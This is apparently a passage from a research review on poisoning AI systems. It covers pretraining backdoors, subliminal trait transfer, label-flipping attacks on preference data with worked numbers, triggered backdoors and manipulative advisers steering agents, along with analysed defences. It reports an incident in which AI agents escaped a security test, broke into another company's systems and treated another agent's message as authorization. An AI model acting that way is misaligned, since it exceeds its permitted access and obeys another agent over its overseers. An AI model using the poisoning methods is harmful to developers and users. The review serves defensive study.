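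Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text could weaken a backdoor, but they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models that carry out commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, used only clean data afterwards and checked whether the trigger made the finished model issue a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. With the more effective of two types of trigger, this happened for 13.1% of requests in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With the other type, the largest model's figure was 10.5%.

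The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning. Trusted items would not reveal it either, for the same reason, unless one happened to contain the trigger.

The attack was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used about 2,500 instead of roughly 500,000, the less effective trigger worked on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. This was still ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor, so their figure may not apply to more complicated behaviour that has to survive post-training. Hu and colleagues also trained all three of their models on the same amount of text, whereas developers usually train larger models on more.

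Poisoned text must also get through the developers' filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a public comment on a web page would end up in training data. They inserted comments into stored copies of pages to avoid affecting real sites. They detected comments on 3.4% of pages. About 72% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% as the share of all pages that could carry poison, whether or not they do. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one modern training set.

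Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favored one company over a rival. Post-training removed more of this bias from larger models. The smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for backdoors. Perhaps ordinary post-training can correct a bias that shows up in normal conversation but not behavior that appears only with its trigger. Neither team tested the two kinds of poison side by side, so this explanation is a guess.

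Filtering is hard because missing even a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough for an attack to work. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the crudest kinds of poison but kept about two-thirds of the biased claims. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check what a model is about to do, for instance by screening its commands, restricting its access or asking a person to confirm risky steps. These checks don't require knowing the trigger, but they slow the system down and can only catch harm that is visible in the model's actions.

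### Traits that pass through harmless data

Developers also train models on text written by other models. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits that the text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student to name its favorite animal, it sometimes says "cat".

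Checking the examples one by one can't prevent this, because nothing is wrong with any of them. The effect also seems to depend on a close match between teacher and student. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from teachers and students built on the same model, and that results are mixed when their models differ. An attacker using the effect would therefore need to know something about the learner, as in the ridge example.

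Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student, a common shortcut called LoRA, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one case, a student that had learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves named wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed the standard instructions that had accompanied the training data, the figure was about 13%. They could not examine the OpenAI training service with which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it works.

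Other work from 2026 suggests that the effect isn't limited to favorite animals or lists of numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* reports that it also occurs when the training data are faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when their content contradicted the preference. *Beyond Owls* reports that a backdoor, a tendency to hack and an improved ability to count letters also transferred, though the results were sensitive to the set-up. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, training on data from a teacher with one preference also strengthened similar preferences in the student, sometimes more than it strengthened the original one. A developer who tests only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss others that the student has picked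 up.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reviews methods that look for the hidden signal in whole datasets, or in a model's internal activity, instead of in single examples. One existing defence compares models trained on several datasets for the same task and keeps the behaviour they share. This relies on only a minority of the datasets carrying the trait, much as using the median relies on most examples being honest. It also stops the student from showing the trait without stopping the student from learning it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. This lets a developer judge the informant as well as the message, but the developer has to know which traits to test for.

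## Corrupted demonstrations and preferences in reward learning

Poisoned text can give a language model false beliefs or hidden behaviours, and poisoned feedback can change the goal a system learns to pursue.

### How errors get into feedback

Suppose a household robot learns to tidy a living room from several kinds of feedback. Each kind can go wrong by accident or because someone means harm.

| Feedback | Honest error | Deliberate corruption |
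|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A clumsy person knocks over a vase, and the robot infers that breakages don't matter | A thief shows the robot that watches belong by the open window |
| Comparison of two videos | A rater clicks on the wrong video | A rater picks the video they think is worse |
| Photo of the finished room | Every photo happens to show a sunny day, so the robot learns to open the curtains | Someone picks sunny photos to cause this mistake |
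| Correction | A person stops the robot to answer the phone, and the robot infers that it was doing something wrong | A person stops the robot whenever it does its job well |

Like the misleading photo of the red cup, the sunny photos would pass any check for accuracy.

Most research on corrupted feedback concerns comparisons, because developers use them to train language models. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that comparisons are also hard to check, because a preference has no correct answer and an unusual one may be dishonest or sincere. Developers often collect comparisons from anonymous people online. An attacker could sign up as a rater, bribe existing raters or infect their devices.

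Developers use comparisons in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they skip the reward model and train the language model to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

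### What a flipped label does

Both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward, R, and assumes that people choose between answers A and B with these odds:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If many people compare the same two answers, the best estimate of the gap is the natural logarithm of the votes for A divided by the votes for B. If 80 of 100 people prefer A, the estimated gap is ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

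An attacker who wants B to win would flip only votes for A. The table compares this with flipping the same number of labels at random.

| Labels flipped | Votes for A and B after a targeted attack | Gap | Expected gap if the flips are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 and 20 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 70 and 30 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 60 and 40 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 50 and 50 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 31 | 49 and 51 | −0.04 | 0.46 |

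The attacker needs 31 flips to reverse the result, while random flips would have to affect more than half of the labels. An attacker who can only add votes needs 61, because each added vote for B reduces A's lead by one, while a flip reduces it by two.

Much smaller shares can be enough when a feature is rare. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and in ten of them one answer names a certain brand. The two answers in each of these pairs are otherwise equally good. If raters prefer the answer without the brand in nine of the ten pairs, naming the brand lowers an answer's reward by ln 9, or about 2.2. If an attacker flips eight of those nine labels, naming the brand raises the reward by the same amount.

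Those eight labels are 0.08% of the data. The other 9,990 comparisons don't involve the brand, so they can't correct the error, and adding a million more like them wouldn't help. A test of the reward model on similar comparisons would barely detect the change, since the brand appears in only one comparison in a thousand.

### Honest mistakes that more data can't fix

A learner can overcome random mistakes by collecting more data, but mistakes that many raters share don't average out.

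Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a technical question. Answer A is right, answer B is wrong but sounds more confident, and only ten of the raters know the subject. If the other 90 guess, A gets about 55 votes and leads by 0.20 in log-odds. That lead is too small to rely on with 100 raters, but with 10,000 the margin of error would be about 0.04, and A would clearly win. If B's confident tone sways the others so that 70% choose it, A gets only 37 votes and trails by 0.53. With 10,000 raters like these, the learner would become more certain that B is better.

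Raters may also see only part of what happened. Suppose they watch the tidying robot through a camera that can't see behind the sofa. They will prefer a robot that quickly pushes the toys back there to one that takes longer to put them in a box. The robot then learns to hide the mess, even though the raters were honest and careful. A second camera that shows the area behind the sofa would help more than adding raters who see the same footage.

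Raters can disagree without making errors. If half of them prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the estimated reward gap between the two is 0, as if length didn't matter, even though every rater thinks it does. Evenly split questions are also the easiest to manipulate. Flipping ten of 100 labels turns a tie into a gap of 0.41, but an answer that started with 80 votes would still be well ahead after losing ten.

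Users may also reward answers that please them over correct ones. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) identify sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, as a risk of learning from user feedback, and cite OpenAI's disclosure about it that year.

### Attacks on preference datasets

Wu and colleagues studied an attacker who can flip labels but can't change the answers themselves. The attacker wants the reward model to rank one target answer above the others. In a safety dataset of about 30,000 items, the researchers chose the answer that a reward model trained on the original labels ranked lowest. They then flipped 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, and retrained the reward model, which was built from a 7-billion-parameter language model. The retrained model ranked the target above every other answer.

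This figure comes from a single training run on a dataset that made the attack easy. Many of its comparisons involve identical answers, so the attacker had plenty of labels relevant to the target. In three simulated robot control tasks, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time in one task and just over 50% in the other two when 10% of the labels were flipped. With product reviews, flipping 5% of the labels was enough for complete success against a neural network, and 10% was enough against a simpler linear model. In every setting, the poisoned reward models predicted ordinary preferences almost as well as before.

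A corrupted reward model does harm only if it changes the system trained on it. *RLHFPoison* (2023), an early study that used flipped labels to make a language model write longer answers, reports that the attack weakened somewhat during this training because the attacker couldn't influence the reinforcement learning directly. Wu and colleagues found that their attack weakened little. After they flipped 1% of the safety labels, the final language model gave a randomly chosen target answer 93% of the time, up from less than 1%.

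The later training can even strengthen an attack. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model speak well or badly of targets such as Coca Cola or refugees. They added 3,500 comparisons to a public dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to another of 44,000 (4.6%). They then used best-of-N training, in which the model writes N answers to each prompt (here 32), the reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on the picked answers. After three rounds, 18 of their 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning that at least 10% of answers mentioned the target in the intended tone. Praise was easier to teach than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, at least 95% of answers praised the target.

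If 5% of a model's answers mention a brand, the chance that at least one of 32 answers does so is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. A reward model that always scored such answers highest would raise their frequency from 5% to about 81% in one round of best-of-N training. If the starting frequency were 0.1%, the first round would raise it to only about 3%. In the experiments, every attack succeeded if the model mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers before best-of-N training. The attackers had helped raise that rate, because the model had already trained on some of their answers.

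The reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72% with or without the poison, so a standard test would not have detected the poisoning. However, a developer would probably notice a model that praised Coca-Cola in nearly every answer.

Attackers can make the behaviour less obvious by tying it to a trigger. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested this on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They corrupted 3% of the comparisons so that a short, ordinary question at the end of a prompt would make the model mention a chosen company or political topic. The average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model to 82 points in the least resistant.

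Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points in the smallest model, 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 in the 32-billion-parameter one. But in the Llama 2 family, the larger of two models was much more resistant, with an increase of 12 points compared with 67 in the smaller one.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can greatly change a model, but their fitted curves suggest a milder effect when very little of the data is poisoned. For one model, mentions of Tesla roughly quadrupled with each extra percentage point of poisoned data. On that curve, poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise a very low starting rate of mentions by only about 15%.

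The hidden behaviour also appeared with triggers that the models had never seen. In one test, the researchers poisoned prompts dated 2024 or 2025 and left those dated 2022 or 2023 clean. One model's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years but fell to 28 for prompts dated 2026 and 32 for those dated 2027. A developer who blocked the original triggers would therefore not have removed the behaviour.

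### When the attacker is an ordinary user

All of these attackers could edit a dataset. The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study could only write prompts and rate the answers, as any chatbot user can. Such a user can't write the training examples but can prompt the model to produce either a true or a false statement, and then reward the false one.

The researchers mixed 200 malicious ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. Given two statements about an invented animal, the model picked the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before this training. In a test with false financial news, the rate was 73% with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without malicious ratings.

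The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With a few hundred malicious ratings, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, false claims appeared in only 16% of answers. Computer code was an exception, as the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its programs after 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it something new.

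The training method also seemed to matter. Most of these results come from a method that learns from single ratings. With DPO, the rate on two-option questions about the animal was 11%. The researchers call the two methods' effects comparable, but 11% is far below 65%. They also note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

### How many corrupted comparisons an attacker needs

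Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings and much less on their share of the total, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors in web text. A theoretical result seems to conflict with this. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who adds comparisons until the learner adopts a target policy, a rule for how to respond in every situation. They prove that a number of added comparisons proportional to the amount of honest data is always enough.

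The two findings are compatible. The proof gives an upper limit on how many comparisons the attacker needs, so fewer might also work. The lower limit that Nika and colleagues prove for DPO becomes useless once the honest dataset is large enough. The attackers also have different aims, and one who wants to change every response must outweigh all the honest comparisons, not just the few about something rare. Nika and colleagues also show that DPO resists better than RLHF when the attacker's target is far from the model's starting point. Their attacker is unusually powerful because it knows everything about the learner and can construct almost any comparison.

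The number of flips needed also depends on how similar the comparisons are. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse DPO for models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. During training, each comparison pushes the weights in some direction, and flipping its label changes that push by a fixed amount. The attacker must find flips whose changes add up to the total needed to reach the target.

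Suppose that total is 10 and each flip contributes a change of size 1. If all the changes point in the same direction, ten flips are enough. If they are all at right angles to one another, n flips add up to only √n, so the attacker needs at least 100. In general, K flips can't succeed in this example if:

K + μ × K × (K − 1) < 10²

Here μ measures how closely the two most similar changes line up, from 0 if they are at right angles to 1 if they lie along the same line. When μ is 0.5, the attacker needs at least 14 flips.

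This may help explain why so few flips were enough in the safety dataset full of identical answers. It also limits the guarantee, because a single pair of near-duplicates puts μ close to 1 and reduces the proven minimum to ten, however varied the rest of the data is.

In a test on 50 real comparisons, Yang and colleagues quickly found seven flips that brought the trained model close to the attacker's target. They had used seven flips to define that target, so they knew a solution existed. The test provides little evidence about how often an attacker who chose their own target would find one.

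Developers may even have a reason to adopt poisoned comparisons. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training in which 10% of the comparisons taught two models to express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. Both models improved on a benchmark, so a developer who chose data by benchmark scores would have kept the poisoned data. The models learned to rank the negative answers higher but wrote them less often than this ranking suggested. Hillel and colleagues found a similar difference between what their model chose and what it wrote.

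### Defences and what they assume

A defence can't separate good feedback from bad without assuming something about the people who gave it.

| Defence | What it assumes about the teachers |
|---|---|
| Noise-aware training | Their errors are random, and the error rate is known and below half |
| Rater-reliability models | They err independently, and most are right more often than wrong |
| Several raters for each comparison | Most of the raters on nearly every comparison are honest |
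| Corruption-robust learning | At most a known share or number of labels is bad |
| A trusted source | One group is honest, and the developer knows which |
| A median rule | They care about the outcome, and no group of half or more acts together |

**Noise-aware training** corrects for labels that flip at random. If a share e of labels flips, the learner can recover the original share of votes for A:

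original share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier example, 31 random flips out of 100 leave A with an expected 61.4% of the votes. The formula gives (0.614 − 0.31)/0.38 = 0.8, which is correct. After 31 targeted flips, A has 49%, and the formula lowers this to 47%, moving the estimate further towards the attacker's answer.

Fu and colleagues' results are consistent with this weakness. In one experiment, a poisoned model trained with ordinary DPO lost 30 points on the qualities the attacker had targeted. With a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, it lost 29. IPO, a method less prone to overfitting, reduced the drop to 23, but that model's behaviour also changed more when the trigger was absent.

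**Rater-reliability models** can estimate how often people are right even when none of the correct answers are known. A rater's edge is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong, so someone who is right 90% of the time has an edge of 0.8. If three raters judge the same comparisons independently, then for any two of them, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their edges.

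If Amy and Bo agree 82% of the time, the product of their edges is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. If each of them agrees with Cy 58% of the time, the product of Cy's edge and either of theirs is 0.16. Amy's edge squared is 0.64 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.64, so her edge is 0.8. Bo's is the same and Cy's is 0.2, so Amy and Bo are each right 90% of the time and Cy is right 60% of the time. The learner can weight each person's vote by the logarithm of their odds of being right, which is 2.2 for Amy and 0.41 for Cy. Amy's vote counts for slightly more than five votes from people as accurate as Cy.

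However, Amy and Bo would agree just as often if both were wrong 90% of the time, because −0.8 squared is also 0.64. The learner therefore has to either assume that most raters mean well or include some questions with known answers. An attacker can answer those questions honestly and lie about the rest, like the patient deceiver who names familiar objects correctly. The method also fails when people's errors have a common cause. Two accounts that belong to one attacker would agree with each other and look reliable, while the only rater who had looked behind the sofa would seem unreliable.

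**Using several raters for each comparison** makes a small group of attackers less effective. Suppose attackers control 10% of accounts, the developer assigns raters at random, and honest raters all agree. With one rater for each comparison, attackers decide 10% of the results. With three raters, they have a majority on 2.8% of comparisons, and with five, on 0.9%. On a fixed budget, however, using three raters means the system learns from a third as many comparisons, and using five means a fifth as many. This defence doesn't apply directly to ordinary users' ratings, because each user rates a conversation that nobody else has had.

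**Corruption-robust learning** accounts for the worst an attacker could do with a limited share of the data. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), the best possible guarantees in closely related problems allow harm that grows in proportion to the corrupted share. The paper's first algorithm assumes that the data cover all the relevant situations well, and the comparisons involving the rare brand violate this assumption. The attacker corrupted only 0.08% of the dataset, but that included 80% of the labels that mattered.

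A learner can take the median of the demonstrations, as in the earlier defence against poisoned examples. If ten people show a robot how fast to carry soup, the median speed stays safe with up to four saboteurs, but not if all ten make the same mistake. Asking people to compare performances may help in that case, because they can often recognise a better performance than they could give themselves.

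Another approach is to drop the comparisons that would have the greatest effect if an attacker flipped their labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, noting that earlier defences for DPO mostly dealt with random noise or changes in the data. Their method removes the top K comparisons, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. In the models they analyse, the effect of a flip depends on how different the two answers are, so the learner can calculate it without knowing which labels were flipped.

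Suppose a learner trains on 1,000 comparisons, where flipping any of 20 has an effect of 2 and flipping any of the rest has an effect of 0.2. An attacker who can flip 20 comparisons can shift the average training signal by up to 20 × 2/1,000, or 0.04. If the learner drops the 20 comparisons with the largest effect, the attacker can shift it by only about 0.004.

But the dropped comparisons may have been honest and useful. The simplest bound in the paper allows for an error of up to 0.044 from losing them, so in this example the guarantee alone doesn't show that the defence is better than doing nothing. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that dropping comparisons helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the strongest ones. A gentler version of the defence gives comparisons less weight instead of dropping them, which keeps more of the honest information.

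General-purpose defenses did less well in Wu and colleagues' tests. The researchers tried removing unusual comparisons, removing those the model fitted badly, and adding randomness to training. All three had little effect on the attack on the safety dataset, but adding randomness helped considerably in two of the three robot control tasks.

Data from a trusted source can protect a system even when much of the other data is bad. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a reward model trained without the poisoned data to choose among the poisoned language model's answers. It rarely picked an answer that mentioned the attack's target unless most of the answers did. They suggest getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the language model's, so that an attacker would have to corrupt both.

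Using the median of people's reports can remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose five people tell a system how long its answers should be, and they actually want 100, 120, 150, 200 and 300 words. If the system uses the average, honest reports give 174 words, and the person who wants 300 can get it by asking for 930. If it uses the median, honest reports give 150, and asking for 930 instead of 300 changes nothing. As long as everyone prefers lengths closer to their own ideal, nobody can do better by lying alone. However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, and any three of the five could set the result by acting together.

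Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that voting rules that don't use chance have a limit. When people may rank three or more options in any order, and any option can win, every such rule either lets one person decide or sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences.

Payment can also give raters a reason to misreport. If a developer paid raters a bonus for agreeing with the majority, the person who looked behind the sofa would lose the bonus by reporting what was there.

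## Whether language models can tell good advice from bad

A language model keeps taking in information after training. A model asked to buy a laptop, for example, will read sellers' descriptions, reviews and perhaps messages from other AI systems, any of which can contain misleading advice. Unlike poisoned training data, this advice doesn't change the model's parameters, so it affects only the task at hand. But it is easier to plant, because the attacker only has to put text where the model will read it.

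Bad advice can do more damage when the model is an agent, which takes actions as well as answering questions. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which internal OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack Hugging Face. But when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline on a message board the agents had improvised, it took the message as authorization and ran the code.

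### Motives in simple stories and real adverts

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on models from 2024 and early 2025. In the first, one player estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. A second player guessed from a harder picture with the same answer, then either received advice from the first player, which could be dishonest, or secretly saw the first player's actual answer.

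GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. Like people, they moved further towards a number they had spied on than towards one offered as advice. They also moved further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it. The models moved further when asked to reason step by step. In three of four cases they then moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, while people moved about 35%.

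The second experiment used the imaginary advice about credit cards, houses and medicines that Oktar and colleagues had shown to people. Each language model rated how much each adviser cared about the listener, how attractive each payment was and how good the recommended option seemed. Oktar and colleagues' mathematical model, which served as the benchmark, predicted the last rating from the other two.

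| Language model | Correlation with the yardstick | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 0.326 | 0.643 |

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the yardstick was 0.793 when the advice was addressed to the model, but −0.141 when a user asked for help with advice they had received. But Wu and colleagues limited these models to 750 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, which a reasoning model can use up before it finishes reasoning. They also ran the reasoning models only 10 times per condition, compared with at least 40 for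 the others.

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos and removed the product names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product, the value of the deal to the channel and the channel's concern for its viewers. The correlations between these ratings and the yardstick now ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised all 12 correlations, eight of them significantly, but the highest was only 0.31. Even with this reminder, the yardstick usually fitted the ratings of the longest messages worse than those of the shortest, perhaps because other details influenced the ratings.

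These low correlations don't show that the adverts misled the models. Every channel had a sponsor, so incentives probably varied less than in the stories. The yardstick also leaves out the information an advert gives about the product. Wu and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the same adverts, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

Other research measures what models choose rather than how they rate things. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an earlier study in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and persuasive text caused large, predictable shifts in AI shopping agents' choices.

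### Six agents and an adviser

Robinson and colleagues tested six more recent models: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Each worked as an agent on three kinds of task. In web navigation, it had to follow links to find a video game download while avoiding viruses. In online purchases, it had to choose the best of four listings, one of which was a scam. In code merging, it had to choose which of four proposed changes would safely fix a program.

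Another model, GPT-5, acted as the adviser. It had the right answer and instructions to steer the agent towards or away from it. In one purchase, the malicious adviser praised a $40,000 classic convertible for costing half as much as its rivals, while the benevolent adviser warned that the price was suspiciously low.

| Task | Number of tasks | Success with no adviser | With a malicious adviser | With a benevolent adviser |
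|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 4 | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Code merging | 10 | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Online purchases | 10 | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Average | | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Without an adviser, each model succeeded between 67% and 74% of the time on average. Malicious advice lowered success by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9. When making purchases, agents with a malicious adviser did slightly worse than if they had picked a listing at random. Success without an adviser hardly predicted success with a malicious one.

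The effect is large, but 24 tasks are too few for precise estimates. Claude Opus 4.8's success at web navigation fell by 75 points, a difference of only three tasks out of four. The average also weights the three groups of tasks equally, although web navigation has four tasks and the other groups have ten each.

*BaRe-Mem* (2026) proposes a rule for when an agent should consult advisers at all. If T is the probability that the advice is reliable, consulting is worthwhile when:

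T × (gain from reliable advice) > (1 − T) × (loss from unreliable advice)

Given a gain of 19.9 points and a loss of 40.6, an agent with no protection should read advice only if T, the proportion of its advisers who are benevolent, is above about 0.67.

### Recognising bad advice and following it anyway

Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the action the adviser recommended, from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and benevolent advice 0.54, and all six models rated the two kinds differently. The researchers conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser too much to do so. They suggest that this trust, like sycophancy, may come partly from training on human feedback.

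The experiment's results have other possible explanations. Some harmful advice could have received a good rating even though the average was −0.47. The agents also had to reply with only a number or letter, so they couldn't discuss the advice before choosing. And the agents' instructions introduced the adviser without any hint that it might be hostile, so some deference was reasonable.

Still, a similar gap appears in other studies. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources made conflicting estimates. In one version, a source claimed that a company kept 75% of its customers, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400. The true margin for that sample size would be more than 50 times larger. Every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when asked to review the claim by itself. But when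 the models had to combine all four sources, they seldom questioned the claim, and sometimes relied on the source even after calling the figure suspicious.

Across three topics, a lone dissenter gained about 74% as much influence from impossible statistics as from valid ones. This was partly because the models had trouble recognizing the flaws. They rarely spotted the one in the marketing example, even when they reviewed it alone.

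Models can also judge an informant correctly but fail to use that judgement well. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models could identify the most reliable of four peers from the peers' past answers more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. In the repeated negotiations in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents formed accurate views of whom to trust, but their results did not improve significantly unless they also had guidance on using those views. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports that two models reached fewer destinations when a map containing everything they needed was accompanied by misleading directions.

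### A filter for advice

Robinson and colleagues' remedy keeps the adviser's arguments away from the part of the system that makes decisions. It tracks λ, a belief between 0 and 1 about how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5. (In the credit card model, λ stood for the speaker's actual benevolence.) For each piece of advice, the filter works as follows:

1. The model reads the advice and reports only which action it recommends, such as "buy listing C".
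2. In a separate conversation, without the adviser's words, the model rates that action from −1 to 1. Call this rating v.
3. In a third conversation, also without the advice, the model picks the action it would have chosen alone.
4. The filter takes (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of the advice if the adviser is benevolent and (1 − v)/2 if the adviser is malicious. Bayes' rule turns these into a posterior.
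5. It moves λ part of the way to the posterior: new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (posterior − λ).
6. If the two actions differ, the filter compares λ with τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. It follows the advice if λ is higher and the model's own choice if τ is higher.

For the first piece of advice, these steps simplify to λ = 0.5 + v × |v|/4. A rating of 0.5 raises λ to 0.56, a rating of −0.5 lowers it to 0.44, and even a perfect rating raises it only to 0.75. If the model succeeds 70% of the time alone, a new adviser can overrule it only with advice rated above about 0.89.

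The researchers compared the filter with a simple warning in the prompt that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative.

| Protection | Success with a malicious adviser | With a benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Filter | 67% | 74% |

The filter restores most of the performance lost to malicious advice, but it also removes nearly all the benefit of good advice. The models succeeded 71% of the time with no adviser, and a benevolent adviser adds only about 3 points to that with the filter, compared with 20 without it. The filter also uses more tokens than the warning because it queries the model three times for each decision.

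Setting τ to 0.5 gives a better trade-off on some tasks. The filter then follows a new adviser's advice if the model rates it above zero and ignores it if the rating is negative. On 20 code-merging and online-purchase tasks, each involving a single decision, this raised the average success rate with a malicious adviser from 31% without protection to about 57%. With a benevolent adviser, the rate was about 97%, compared with 95% without protection.

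In web navigation, by contrast, the models succeeded only 33% of the time with a benevolent adviser and τ at 0.5, compared with 79% on their own. One likely reason is that the websites looked so dangerous that the models gave even the right links an average rating of 0.05.

The filter is only as good as these ratings. Robinson and colleagues also tested the models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The models were worse at recognizing bad moves there, and the simple warning worked better than the filter against malicious advice. A more basic problem is that the model rates advice using its own understanding of the task, so it is most likely to give good advice a low rating when it is wrong, which is when advice is most valuable.

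A patient deceiver could exploit the filter too. Three pieces of advice with perfect ratings raise λ from 0.5 to 0.94. If the adviser then recommends something the model rates at −0.5, λ falls only to 0.91. This is above a τ of 0.7, so the filter would follow advice the model had just rated as harmful. The experiments don't test this, because their advisers were consistently good or consistently bad. A rule that also rejected any single piece of advice with a low enough rating would prevent this exploit.

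*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) supports weighing an adviser against the model's own ability. It finds that the same source can help a model on questions it handles poorly and harm it on questions it handles well. For all nine models tested, no rule based on the source alone was optimal. This suggests that τ should vary from question to question, whereas Robinson and colleagues used one value for each model and kind of task.

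### When models resist

A model that refuses all advice would look impressive in a test that included only bad advice. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore challenged seven models both when their answers were right and when they were wrong. They measured discernment with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of valid corrections accepted) − z(share of false corrections accepted)

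Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A model that accepts 84% of valid corrections and 16% of false ones has a d′ of about 2. A model that accepts 98% of valid corrections and 50% of false ones also has a d′ of about 2, although it accepts corrections much more readily.

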